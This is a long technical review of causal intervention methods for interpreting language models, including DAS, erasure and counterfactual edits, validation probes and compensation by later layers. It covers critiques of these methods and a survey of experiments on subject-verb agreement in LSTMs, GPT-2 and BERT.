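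Arora and colleagues conclude that the mechanisms develop in discrete stages. However, Pythia's saved copies are a thousand steps apart at this point in training, so a change that took several hundred steps would also look sudden. DAS found some effect even in the untrained model, so an effect at a given step does not by itself show that the model has learned anything. The positions that mattered were mostly the same with probe directions as with DAS, which eases this concern somewhat.

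*Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald, 2025) later used DAS to test whether one direction works across different filler-gap constructions. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues, 2026) used it to test whether one direction works across languages.

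### Effects the model may not normally produce

In the worked example, the base (1, 2) and the source (4, 2) had the same second coordinate, but the swap changed it, producing the edited vector (2.08, 3.44). Suppose the first coordinate encodes the subject's number but later layers don't use it, and changing the second coordinate would affect the verb. The swap would then change the verb through the second coordinate, which the subject's number never normally affects. An experimenter who looked only at the output would wrongly conclude that the model uses the encoded number.

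In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue that DAS can find such directions in real models. A swap along *a* works if the two inputs differ along *a* and moving along *a* can change the output. But *a* can get the first property from one direction and the second from another, unrelated one. The first direction is disconnected, meaning it distinguishes the inputs but doesn't affect later layers. The other is dormant, meaning it hardly varies between inputs but would change the output if it did.

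Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that copies a number *x* to its output. Its hidden layer is *h* = (*x*, 0, *x*), and its output is 0 × *h*₁ + 2 × *h*₂ + 1 × *h*₃, so only *h*₃ carries *x* to the output. If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, swapping *h*₃ changes the base's hidden layer to (1, 0, 5) and the output to 5, as expected. Swapping along the diagonal direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 instead changes the hidden layer to (3, 2, 1). The output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, even though *h*₁ has no connection to the output and *h*₂ is zero for every real input.

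Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, using sentences like "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave a book to", where the correct next word is the name that appears only once. Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 record whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening pair, and that heads in later layers use this to pick the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but had seemed to contribute little. They trained DAS on this MLP and on the residual stream, the running vector to which every layer adds its output. They then measured how much each swap reduced the correct name's lead over the wrong name in GPT-2's output scores. At 100% the two names score equally, and above 100% the wrong name scores higher.

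| State swapped | Reduction in preference, % | Answers flipped, % |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8 | 0.0 |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6 | 54.8 |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5 | 63.1 |

The MLP's hidden layer has 3,072 units, but its output has only 768 dimensions, so at least three-quarters of the hidden dimensions form a nullspace, where changes have no effect on later layers. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the DAS direction that lay in this nullspace, most of its effect disappeared. The same check on the residual-stream direction barely changed its effect. They conclude that the residual-stream direction reflects GPT-2's normal computation and that the MLP direction activates a pathway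 that is normally inactive.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include several of the developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They point out that a layer's inputs naturally vary in some directions that later weights map to zero, so even a faithful direction will usually have a disconnected part. They show that *h*₃ in the copying network has one too. They calculate that the swap gives 1.8 instead of 5 after this part is removed, so the one direction that everyone agrees is correct would fail the check. But they do not rescale the shortened direction to length 1, as the swap formula assumes. With rescaling, the swap gives 5. The example therefore does not discredit the check, though Wu and colleagues are right that a disconnected part does not prove an illusion.

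They also question whether there was a real effect to explain. The MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of answers, which they regard as finding nothing. Their own DAS experiments gave nearly the same figures, 4% in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream. A model that lowers the probability of its answer from 0.505 to 0.5025 has lost about half of its preference without changing its answer. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components often contribute to one signal, so three that each shifted it by half would together change the answer.

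Makelov and colleagues also tested factual recall, training each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that a direction trained this way only has to return the source's answer. They recommend training on many examples and testing on others.

The two groups agree on the measurements and on where GPT-2 mainly stores the position of the name. The swap of the whole MLP layer is the most informative row for deciding whether GPT-2 uses the MLP's copy, because it inserts a state the model really computes. That swap did not push GPT-2 towards the wrong name at all, so the effect of swapping only a direction within that state is poor evidence that GPT-2 uses the copy.

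### Matching any network to any algorithm

DAS assumes that a rotation is enough to separate a variable from everything else in the representation. Some properties may be encoded nonlinearly, however, and causal abstraction allows any invertible map φ in place of the rotation. To perform the swap, the experimenter applies φ to both representations, exchanges some of the resulting coordinates, and applies the inverse of φ.

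In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that without limits on φ, any network matches any algorithm for the task under five assumptions, which makes a match uninformative. The inputs must be countable, as sentences are. At every layer, different inputs must produce different states, and each possible output must be reachable from some state. The network must have room to compute the algorithm's variables in the right order, and it must solve the task. Because each state identifies its input, φ can then act as a lookup table. For every combination of base and source, it can lead to a state from which the network gives the same output as the algorithm.

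Training can find such maps in practice. Sutter and colleagues returned to the task with the two names and tested an algorithm whose one variable records which name is repeated. When φ was an eight-layer neural network, the algorithm matched untrained, randomly initialized Pythia models almost perfectly. When φ was a rotation, it matched the 410-million-parameter model closely only once that model was fully trained, and the accuracy of the match rose roughly in step with the model's own accuracy on the task. This makes the results with rotations look more meaningful, but Sutter and colleagues say they cannot justify that intuition formally. Rotations also sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task.

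The choice of map can change conclusions about where a network computes something. In a small network that judged whether two pairs of objects were both equal or both unequal, the intermediate comparisons were much harder to find with rotations in the third layer than in earlier ones. This difference disappeared with a nonlinear map.

Testing on new material is a partial remedy. The nonlinear map failed on sentences containing names that had not occurred in training, as a lookup table would be expected to, whereas a map that had captured a general variable should still work. Sutter and colleagues advise restricting φ to linear functions if there is reason to expect a linear encoding, and otherwise weighing the map's accuracy against its complexity. They compare this to the unresolved dispute over how complex a probe should be.

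### Joining two unrelated features

Restricting the map to linear functions does not fully solve the problem. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a deliberately absurd agreement rule in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. English has no such rule, and Pythia 1B does not follow it. The experimenters trained a map to swap "gender" so that the verb changed from "is" to "are" when the source was "The woman next to the counter" instead of "The man next to the counter".

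Rotations had some effect but could not do this reliably. A slightly more flexible map succeeded at many layers. It rotated the representation, applied an invertible linear map to just two of the new coordinates, and swapped one of them. With a rotation alone, the swap must change the representation along the same direction it measures. The extra linear step lets it measure mostly gender and change mostly number, amplifying the difference as needed.

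Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. They prove that a linear map can create one whenever one direction separates the inputs cleanly enough and another controls the output. Under stricter conditions, so can a rotation, which means ordinary DAS can create one as well. The disconnected and dormant directions of Makelov and colleagues are a special case, because in general neither direction has to be inactive. Pythia presumably uses gender to choose pronouns and number to choose verbs, so checking for a disconnected part might not reveal the problem.

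Sutter and colleagues learned more by moving sentences to points all over the plane formed by the two coordinates and plotting how the output changed. For ordinary number agreement, unedited singular sentences lay where the model preferred singular verbs, and unedited plural sentences lay where it preferred plural verbs. For the absurd rule, masculine and feminine sentences were separated along one diagonal, but the verb changed along the other. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the wider problem of interventions that produce states unlike any the model normally computes. Parasite features can be harder to spot, because an edited state may resemble one that the model computes for other sentences.

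The hypothesis that gender determines verb number is implausible, but the same thing happened with a plausible one about addition. To add 27 and 64, a model might compute whether to carry a one from the units to the tens. Rotations had not revealed such a variable in Llama 3.1 8B, but a swap found with the more flexible map changed the answer from 91 to 81, the sum without the carried one. Sutter and colleagues then erased the two-dimensional subspace that contained the swap. Accuracy on two-digit sums fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so Llama hardly needed the subspace. Other parts of the network might have compensated for the loss, and Llama might still compute a carry and encode it nonlinearly.

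## Checking that an edit did what was intended

A drop in accuracy after a property is erased may come from damage to other information, and unchanged accuracy may mean that the property survived elsewhere. Experimenters can't tell from the model's output whether either has happened, so they also have to examine the edited representation.

### Completeness, selectivity and reliability

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, proposed checking edits with validation probes. One probe predicts the property the edit targets, and another predicts a property the edit should leave unchanged. Neither is used in the edit. They are trained on separate sentences, chosen so that the two properties are statistically independent, because otherwise a probe for one property could succeed by detecting the other.

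Completeness measures how close the target property's probe comes to the ideal output after the edit. The distance δ between two probability distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between them. For a counterfactual edit,

completeness = 1 − δ(*P*_after, *P*_goal),

where *P*_goal gives the new value a probability of 1. If the edit switches singular to plural, completeness is simply the probability that the probe then gives to "plural". For erasure, the goal is an equal probability for each of the property's *k* values:

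completeness = 1 − *k*/(*k* − 1) × δ(*P*_after, *P*_uniform).

If an experimenter erases grammatical number and the probe still gives "plural" a probability of 0.9, the distance from an even split is 0.4 and completeness is 0.2.

Selectivity compares the other probe's output before and after the edit:

selectivity = 1 − δ(*P*_after, *P*_before)/*m*,

where *m* is the largest shift possible from *P*_before. If the probability of "plural" for a noun that should not change moves from 0.8 to 0.6, the shift is 0.2, *m* is 0.8 and selectivity is 0.75.

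Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness (*C*) and selectivity (*S*), 2*CS*/(*C* + *S*). It is lower than the ordinary average when the two scores differ. With a completeness of 0.9 and a selectivity of 0.5, for example, reliability is 0.64 and the ordinary average is 0.7. An edit that does nothing has perfect selectivity, but its reliability is close to zero.

### Six methods compared on verb agreement

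Canby and colleagues tested six methods on BERT with Wikipedia sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where BERT must prefer "locks" to "lock". The edits targeted the grammatical number of the subject, "boy", and were supposed to preserve that of the noun just before the gap, "keys". They edited only the vector at the gap. Without edits, BERT chose the right verb 98.6% of the time. The last-layer validation probes predicted the subject's number with 99.4% accuracy and the other noun's with 88.4%.

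INLP and RLACE erase grammatical number, while AlterRep changes it using INLP's classifiers. The other three methods, FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack, were originally developed to fool classifiers. They follow the gradient of a nonlinear probe to make it predict the opposite number, with a limit on how far each coordinate can move. FGSM takes one step, PGD takes 40, and AutoAttack combines several procedures. The table gives last-layer scores for each method at the strength where it was most reliable.

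| Method | Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Counterfactual, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Counterfactual, nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Counterfactual, nonlinear | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Counterfactual, nonlinear | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Erasure, linear | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Erasure, linear | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

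No method was reliable at every layer. The gradient methods did best in layers 1 to 9 and AlterRep did best in layers 10 to 12, while the erasers came last at almost every layer. FGSM and PGD had the best scores overall, at layer 4. Canby and colleagues suggest that BERT may encode number less linearly in its early and middle layers. Vectors from those layers still pass through many nonlinear steps before BERT predicts a word, while vectors from the last layer pass through few.

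INLP and AlterRep gave very different results even though they use the same classifiers. A completeness of 0.33 means that after INLP the validation probe still gave either singular or plural a probability of about 83% on average. Canby and colleagues think the problem is erasure itself. A singular subject has a plural counterpart, but no English sentence has a subject without number, so an erased vector resembles nothing in the probe's training data.

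If so, the low scores partly reflect how the probe behaves on unfamiliar vectors. The scoring rule may also lower them. About 70% of the test sentences had singular subjects, and a probe that fell back on this proportion once number was gone would score only 0.6. Canby and colleagues, however, see no reason for a probe to do this if it was never trained on erased vectors. The validation probes were also nonlinear, so they could detect traces that linear erasers are not designed to remove. With linear validation probes, INLP and RLACE had higher completeness. The comparison is a good reason to prefer counterfactual edits where they are possible, but it doesn't show that number survived in a form that BERT could use. The comparison also did not include LEACE.

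More reliable edits generally changed BERT's behaviour more. After AlterRep edits at the last layer, BERT chose the wrong verb almost every time. This is weaker evidence than it seems that BERT uses the subject's number. The last-layer vector at the gap directly determines the verb, and a correct verb has the same number as its subject, so an edit meant to change the subject's number there may do little more than change the answer.

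The selectivity scores measure the effect on only one other property. An edit could preserve the grammatical number of "keys" and still destroy information about tense or word meaning.

### An edit guided by the model's output

*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* used the same scores on Llama 3 8B Instruct and Pythia 70M and introduced an edit that needs no probe to guide it. The method takes two candidate words, such as "is" and "are", and repeatedly moves the vector in the direction that most increases the score of "are" minus the score of "is". At the last layer, this direction is the difference between the two words' output weights.

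On the Wikipedia sentences, the method's reliability was 0.87 in Llama and 0.89 in Pythia, compared with 0.77 and 0.49 for AlterRep. The method has to lower the old verb's score as well as raise the new verb's. When the experimenters only raised the new verb's score, completeness in Llama fell from 0.94 to 0.74. FGSM was more reliable on one of CausalGym's filler-gap tasks, scoring 0.96 in Llama compared with the method's 0.63. Many of the CausalGym selectivity scores were a perfect 1.0 for every method, probably because the property the edit was meant to preserve was the type of a nearby preposition, which hardly varies within some templates.

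The edit follows whatever direction changes the verb, so a strong enough edit is guaranteed to change it. A high score here is therefore not evidence that the model uses grammatical number. The experimenters evaluated the edit only with validation probes, and found that pushing the model towards "are" also makes an independent probe classify the subject as plural.

### Collateral damage

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a probe can rely on the wrong information even when the right information is sufficient. They assumed that some coordinates of the representation encode the property and others encode information for the task, and that the property's coordinates are enough for perfect classification. A probe trained to maximize the margin between classes will still use the task's coordinates if they match the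 property in the cases closest to the boundary.

Suppose a model represents each word with two coordinates, *p* and *m*. The sign of *p* always gives the word's grammatical number, positive for plural, while *m* encodes something else, and its sign alone determines the model's output. Most plural words lie at (*p*, *m*) = (1, 1) and most singular words at (−1, −1), but a few plural words lie at (3, −1) and a few singular ones at (−3, 1). A boundary at *p* = 0 separates plural from singular with a margin of 1, but a boundary at *p* + *m* = 0 does so with a margin of √2. The widest-margin probe for number therefore has the direction (1, 1). Removing that direction, as INLP does, changes (*p*, *m*) to ((*p* − *m*)/2, (*m* − *p*)/2). This makes *m* zero for most words, so the model can no longer answer for them, even though it never used number.

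To test this in practice, Kumar and colleagues trained classifiers on data in which a property never varied, so using it could not have helped the classifiers. One classifier, based on RoBERTa, predicted whether one sentence contradicted another, and the property was the presence of negation words such as "no" and "never". INLP should not have affected this classifier's accuracy. But whenever negation correlated with contradiction in the data used to fit INLP, repeated projections eventually reduced accuracy to chance. In two collections of tweets, accuracy fell below 60%. Under amnesic probing, these drops would have counted as evidence that the classifiers used the property.

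Stopping INLP early did not solve the problem. In a synthetic task, by the time accuracy began to fall, the projections had mixed the two kinds of information and made the classifier more sensitive to the irrelevant property than it had been at the start.

Canby and colleagues reply that this criticism concerns models retrained after erasure, whereas causal probing does not retrain the model. This reply only partly holds, because Kumar and colleagues kept the task classifier frozen in their main INLP experiments and retrained it only in an additional one. Canby and colleagues also point out, more convincingly, that the criticism had been tested only on erasure, not on counterfactual edits.

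Erasure cannot be both fully complete and fully selective, because a probe can guess a noun's number from anything the representation encodes about nearby words like "these" or "many". Erasing number completely therefore also damages that information. The gold-label control can reveal such damage, but if the label itself helps to predict the answer, returning it will also restore some accuracy that the model lost for other reasons.

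### Redundant copies

An edit can also change too little. If a representation encodes a sentence's structure twice, a probe may learn from one copy while the later layers use the other. An edit that follows the probe's gradient then leaves the model's output unchanged.

Tucker and colleagues found evidence of such redundancy in BERT. They split each word's vector at layer 4 into two halves and estimated how much information each contained about the word's depth in the parse tree. The first half contained 2.2 nats (a unit of information), the second 2.6, and the whole vector 2.7. If the halves had contained separate information, the whole vector would have contained about 4.8. The question-answering and inference versions of BERT showed the same pattern.

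Their solution, the dropout probe, sets a random part of the vector to zero in each batch of training examples. Because any one copy of the information may be missing, the probe learns to use them all. The experimenters then switch off the dropout and edit the vector as before. The gradient now changes every copy the probe has learned to use.

In the original BERT, edits based on ordinary depth probes had little or no effect on the choice between singular and plural verbs. Edits based on probes trained with 40% dropout had a much larger effect. They also changed the answers of the question-answering model, which had seemed not to use syntax, on prompts such as "I saw the men and the women were tall. Who was tall?" Effects were smaller for ambiguous relative clauses and for phrases like "with the telescope". Dropout made the probes slightly worse at parsing, so better parsing does not explain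 the larger effects. But part of the earlier null result came from undertrained probes. Edits based on ordinary distance probes had a small effect when the probes were trained for up to 100 rounds, and a smaller one when Tucker and colleagues stopped training at 30, as the earlier study had.

They also gave the question-answering model the correct parse for prompts such as "The person saw the keys by the cabinet which was green. What was green?" This improved its answers, which random damage would be unlikely to do. Two models trained for natural language inference did not respond to any of the edits. One of them was 99% accurate on test sentences designed to require syntax, yet no edit to its representations of the ambiguous sentences changed its predicted probabilities by more than one percentage point. This null result is more convincing than one from ordinary probes, but it still depends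 on the probe having found every copy of the syntactic information.

A dropout probe has to use every informative coordinate, so it may also use coordinates that merely correlate with syntax. Its greater completeness may therefore come with lower selectivity.

### Compensation by later layers

Besides having redundant copies from the start, a network can change what its later parts compute in response to an intervention. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) showed that disabling one attention layer of a language model caused another layer to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, so it is not simply a result of training a network to cope with missing parts.

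To measure compensation, researchers compare a component's direct contribution to the right word's score with how much that score drops when they remove the component. If an attention head directly adds 2 points but removing it lowers the score by only 0.5, the rest of the network has made up the other 1.5. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found such compensation in models of various sizes and families, on the 2% of tokens where each head contributed most. It was usually incomplete, so removing a head still lowered the score by a small but noticeable amount. It occurred even for heads in the last layer of Pythia 1B, which have no later attention or MLP layers that could compensate.

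Other parts of a model may compensate for an ablation, so a small drop in performance can greatly understate what the ablated component normally does. After erasing a property, experimenters can check whether the model has restored it by probing the layers above the edit. Elazar and colleagues did this and found that BERT's later layers had partly restored word classes. Experimenters can also erase the property at every layer, although this increases the risk of collateral damage.

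### States outside the model's normal range

An edited vector may be unlike any that the later layers normally receive, even if it only combines values from two real vectors. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* gives the example of states that fill a disc of radius *r*. Taking the first coordinate from the point (*r*, 0) and the second from (0, *r*) produces (*r*, *r*), which lies outside the disc. The paper also found that, in language models, mean-difference edits, Boundless DAS and sparse autoencoder reconstructions moved representations away from their natural distribution.

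Such a shift is harmless if later layers ignore the direction in which the vector moved, but harmful if it activates a pathway that natural inputs leave inactive. The same paper constructs a small network in which one unit computes *h*₁ + *h*₂ − *h*₃ − *h*₄ and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. The unit outputs zero for every natural input. Adding the average difference between two classes to the state (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), for which the unit outputs 0.5. The network's decision switches to the other class, as intended, but only because of a unit that has no effect on the decision for natural inputs.

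The obvious check, measuring how far the edited vector lies from natural ones, can fail badly, as Liu and Chen (2026) showed in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*. They added hidden pathways to four language models with up to 7 billion parameters, then tested interventions on verb agreement and the choice between "he" and "she". The pathways were inactive for every test sentence, but some interventions activated them. Liu and Chen switched the pathways off to find out which successful interventions had depended on them.

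On the pronoun task, distance to the nearest natural vector identified these false successes worse than chance (0.5), with AUROC scores of 0.21 to 0.46. The false successes tended to lie closer to natural vectors than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a small edit was enough to trigger a planted pathway, while the model's own mechanism often needed a larger edit.

DAS readily used the planted pathways. On the pronoun task, when the pathways pushed individual units outside their normal range, 81 to 100% of DAS's successes came mainly through those pathways. On verb agreement, the share ranged from less than 1% in GPT-2 to 76% in Qwen2.5 7B.

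Liu and Chen rerun the edited model instead of measuring distance. During the rerun, they keep each later MLP unit within the range it has in natural runs with the same output. If the decision then disappears, it depended on abnormal activity. The test was good at detecting pathways that pushed individual units out of range, with AUROC scores of 0.82 to 1.00. It was much less reliable when each unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural.

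In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions with standard methods relied mainly on out-of-range units. The exception was a version of DAS that Liu and Chen barred from using the most important directions. When they excluded only a few directions in Qwen, about 30% of this version's successes on verb agreement relied mainly on out-of-range units. The low figure for standard methods is evidence only against hidden pathways that push units out of range. The same threshold caught 80 to 94% of false successes when planted pathways did this, but at most 2.6% when each unit stayed in range.

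Editing a second position for comparison can provide further evidence. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) edited Gemma 3's representations at two adjacent tokens. The edits shifted the vectors by similar amounts but had very different effects on the confidence the model expressed, which general disruption would not easily explain.

### What a sound experiment reports

Barez and colleagues cite recent calls for interpretability research to make claims that others can reproduce and could prove wrong. For an intervention on linguistic structure, a sound report includes:

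- the layer, position and strength of the edit, the number of directions it changed, and the results at other strengths;
- completeness, measured with linear and nonlinear probes that played no part in the edit;
- selectivity for several named properties, especially those that correlate with the target;
- the effects of random directions and gold labels, and of the same edit on a model that does not use the property;
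- after a null result, a search for redundant copies and for signs that later layers restored the property;
- how far the edit moved the model's states from their normal range, both where it was applied and in later layers, and whether the effect depends on abnormal activity;
- the words the model predicted, including in sentences where the edit should have made no difference.

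## Subject-verb agreement

Researchers have used subject-verb agreement in causal experiments more than any other part of grammar. Any number of words can come between a subject and its verb, so a model may have to retain the subject's number over a long distance. In "the keys to the cabinet are", for example, it has to retain the plural number of "keys" past the singular "cabinet". Linguists call an intervening noun that differs from the subject in number, like "cabinet", an attractor. Results are easy to score because the experimenter only has to check which of two verb forms is more probable.

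A model that does well on sentences with attractors must use some encoding of the subject's number. The experiments are designed to identify which encoding it uses and how that information gets from the noun to the verb. Correct agreement does not by itself show that a model uses phrase structure. A model that matched the verb to the first noun in the sentence would also produce "the keys to the cabinet are", though it would fail on "near the cabinet the keys are".

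### Two number units in a recurrent network

The first experiments studied an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a recurrent network that reads one word at a time and updates its memory after each. It had two layers of 650 units and was trained on Wikipedia text. In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) trained a separate probe for each position in sentences where the attractor came three words after the subject and the verb came six words after it. The probe trained at the subject did poorly on later words, but probes trained on the words between the subject and the verb also worked at one another's positions. The network therefore seems to convert number into a second, more stable form soon after the subject. When the network later chose the wrong verb form, the probes were less accurate from the start, before the attractor appeared.

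Giulianelli and colleagues then tried to correct the error where it seemed to arise. They paused the network just after the subject, compared the probe's prediction with the correct grammatical number, and moved the network's states a small step along the gradient that reduced the difference. The network then processed the rest of the sentence as usual. In "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests", the uncorrected network gave "suggest" a slightly higher probability than "suggests". The correction lowered the log-probability of "suggest" from −5.70 to −6.44 and hardly changed that of "suggests".

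Accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on 41 ordinary sentences, a gain of only three sentences. The better evidence comes from 369 nonsense versions, in which random words of the same grammatical type replaced the original ones. Accuracy on these rose from 70.7% to 75.6%, a gain of 18 sentences that familiar pairings of nouns and verbs can't explain.

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, set the same network's 1,300 units to zero one at a time. Only two of these changes consistently lowered accuracy to around chance on sentences with an attractor. Accuracy fell from 92% to 48% on sentences like "the boys near the car greet" without unit 776, and from 87% to 54% on sentences like "the boy near the cars greets" without unit 988. Unit 776 mattered only for plural subjects and unit 988 only for singular ones.

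An LSTM's design helps to explain how a single unit can protect number from an attractor. Each unit updates its memory by the rule

new memory = *f* × old memory + *i* × new input,

where the forget gate *f* and the input gate *i* are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes at every word. With *f* = 1 and *i* = 0, the memory stays exactly as it was. Both number units stored the subject's number and then kept *f* high and *i* low until the verb, so the attractor hardly affected them.

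Another unit, 1150, seems to control these gates. Its activity stayed high from the subject to the verb in several kinds of sentence and dropped right afterwards. It also had unusually strong connections to the gates of both number units. Lakretz and colleagues take these findings as evidence that the network uses syntactic structure to control how long it stores number. The causal evidence for this unit is weaker than for the other two, because removing it alone did not consistently reduce accuracy to chance. Removing it together with other units that tracked syntactic depth lowered accuracy in most sentence types with an attractor.

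When the verb came straight after the subject, the network still handled agreement with either number unit removed. Ten other units encoded the number of the most recent noun, and removing them harmed agreement in these easier sentences more than removing ten random units did. The network thus had a simple short-range system that attractors could disrupt and a long-range system that was mostly robust to them.

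### Neurons in GPT-2

*Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues, 2021) looked for a similar division in transformers. The study tested five sizes of GPT-2, as well as Transformer-XL and XLNet, on six sentence types. It measured each neuron's indirect effect on the verb by replacing the neuron's value with the one it takes when the subject of the same sentence is switched between singular and plural.

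In GPT-2 and Transformer-XL, the most influential neurons had larger effects in higher layers when the verb directly followed the subject, as in "the athlete confuses". When even one adverb separated the two, the effects peaked at the word vectors and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero at the top. In XLNet, the effects approached zero at the top for every sentence type. Finlayson and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 and Transformer-XL have two agreement mechanisms and XLNet has one, perhaps because XLNet learns from many different word orders.

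There may be a simpler explanation. GPT-2 predicts the next word only from the final vector at the last word. If the swapped neurons are those at the subject, the ones in the top layer can therefore affect the verb only when no word comes between subject and verb. In XLNet they would never affect it, because XLNet predicts a word at a separate placeholder position. The two patterns could then reflect whether information about number has to move to another position, not two different ways of computing agreement.

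In one upper layer of GPT-2 Medium, sentence types with more similar structures shared more of their most influential neurons, though Finlayson and colleagues chose the layer that best fitted this pattern. In larger models, the most influential neurons had smaller effects and were spread over more layers. A larger model may therefore have no counterpart to the LSTM's two number units.

GPT-2 was always more confident about the verb after a plural subject than after a singular one. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 may treat plural verbs as the default. Lakretz and colleagues had found a similar advantage for plural subjects in the LSTM. They noted that plural verb forms are usually more common in English because they match the infinitive.

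### From the noun to the verb in BERT

*Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) used INLP to erase number from BERT at one layer and one position at a time. It masked the verb in Wikipedia sentences and erased number at either the subject or the mask. The table shows how many percentage points agreement accuracy dropped as a result. Layer 0 holds the word vectors that enter the first layer.

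| Where number was erased | Layer 0 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | 32 | 29 | 22 | 9 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Masked verb | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 29 | 33 | 23 |

Removing as many random directions lowered accuracy by at most 6 points at layer 0 and at most 1 point elsewhere. BERT therefore depends on grammatical number at the subject's position in its early and middle layers and at the verb's position in its last layers.

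Probes alone would not have shown where the model relied on number. They could read the subject's number from its own vector at every layer, but erasing it had no effect in the last four. At the mask, probes could recover nearly all the information about number by the middle layers, but erasing it there had no effect before layer 9, presumably because later layers could still obtain it from other words.

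Lasri and colleagues also blocked attention between words to trace how information about number reaches the verb. Blocking it in a single layer had almost no effect. Accuracy fell by about 10 points when they stopped the masked verb from attending to the subject across several layers, and by up to 40 when they stopped every word from attending to it. Much of the information about number therefore reaches the verb through other words.

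BERT also encodes number differently at the subject and at the masked verb. An eraser fitted to nouns had little effect at the masked verb, and one fitted to verbs had little effect at the subject. An experimenter who fitted an eraser at one position and applied it at the other could wrongly conclude that BERT did not use number there.

Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, reversed the number instead. They used INLP to find up to eight directions, *b*₁ to *b*ₖ, that separate singular from plural subjects, and edited each vector by

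*h*′ = *h* − α Σ λⱼ*b*ⱼ,

where λⱼ is the component of *h* along *b*ⱼ. Setting α = 1 erases these components and α = 2 reverses their signs. The strongest results came from eight directions with α = 5, which turns a component of 0.5 into −2.

Hao and Linzen tested BERT on sentences from the relative-clause experiment of Ravfogel and colleagues. When they edited every word's vector at layer 8, BERT went from choosing the right verb 91.7% of the time to choosing the wrong one 84.6% of the time. If the edit had only erased number or generally damaged the model, BERT should still have been right about half the time. Such a large reversal is good evidence that BERT's choice of verb depends mainly on a linear encoding of number, at least in sentences built from these templates.

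Editing only the subject at layer 8 had a much weaker effect, leaving BERT right 57.5% of the time. The effect depended on whether another word also revealed the subject's number:

- In "The author that the teachers admire is happy", only "author" shows that the subject is singular. Editing the subject alone, anywhere from layer 0 to layer 6, made BERT choose the wrong verb almost every time.
- In "The author that admires the teachers is happy", the verb "admires" is also singular. Editing "author" had no effect, and neither did editing both "author" and "admires", so BERT must have copied the information to further positions.

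In layers 10 to 12, directions learned from subjects no longer worked, even when Hao and Linzen edited every word. Directions learned at the main verb's position did work, reducing accuracy to 7.6% at layer 12. This fits Lasri and colleagues' finding that nouns and verbs have separate encodings. But the layer 12 edit, like other last-layer edits at the gap, may simply have changed the answer.

Hao and Linzen repeated the main experiment on 25 versions of BERT, each trained from different random starting weights, and got similar results. BERT's reliance on a linear encoding of number is therefore not specific to one training run.

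They also checked for side effects by editing words other than nouns and verbs. Edits along the number directions did not make BERT worse at predicting these words, while edits along eight random directions increased its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, about 53-fold. The comparison may overstate how selective the number directions are, because the edit is proportional to a vector's component along them. A word with no number may have only a small component along these directions, so the edit would barely change its vector.

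### Features for plural

Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, searched for number with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's vector as a short list of active features and then tries to rebuild the vector from them:

*z* = TopK(*W*ₑ*h* + *b*ₑ), *ĥ* = *W*_d *z* + *b*_d.

The list *z* has many more entries than *h*, but TopK sets all except the *k* largest to zero. Training makes *ĥ* as close to *h* as possible. Since only a few features can be active at once, each one tends to represent something fairly specific. The autoencoder gets no labels for grammatical number, so the experimenter has to find out afterwards which features track it.

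Solinsky and Pakhomov looked for features whose values hardly overlapped between singular and plural sentences, such as "The man in the park" and "The men in the park". They then set a feature in one sentence to its value in the other and measured how far the model's preference moved towards the one it had for the other sentence. They used 367 verbs rather than just "is" and "are". The table gives this shift as a percentage for the strongest feature in each model's initial word vectors. The first figure in each cell is for removing the feature from a plural noun and the second for adding it to a singular one.

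| Sentence type | Pythia-70M | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main verb after a prepositional phrase | 63 / 26 | 47 / 25 | 33 / 67 |
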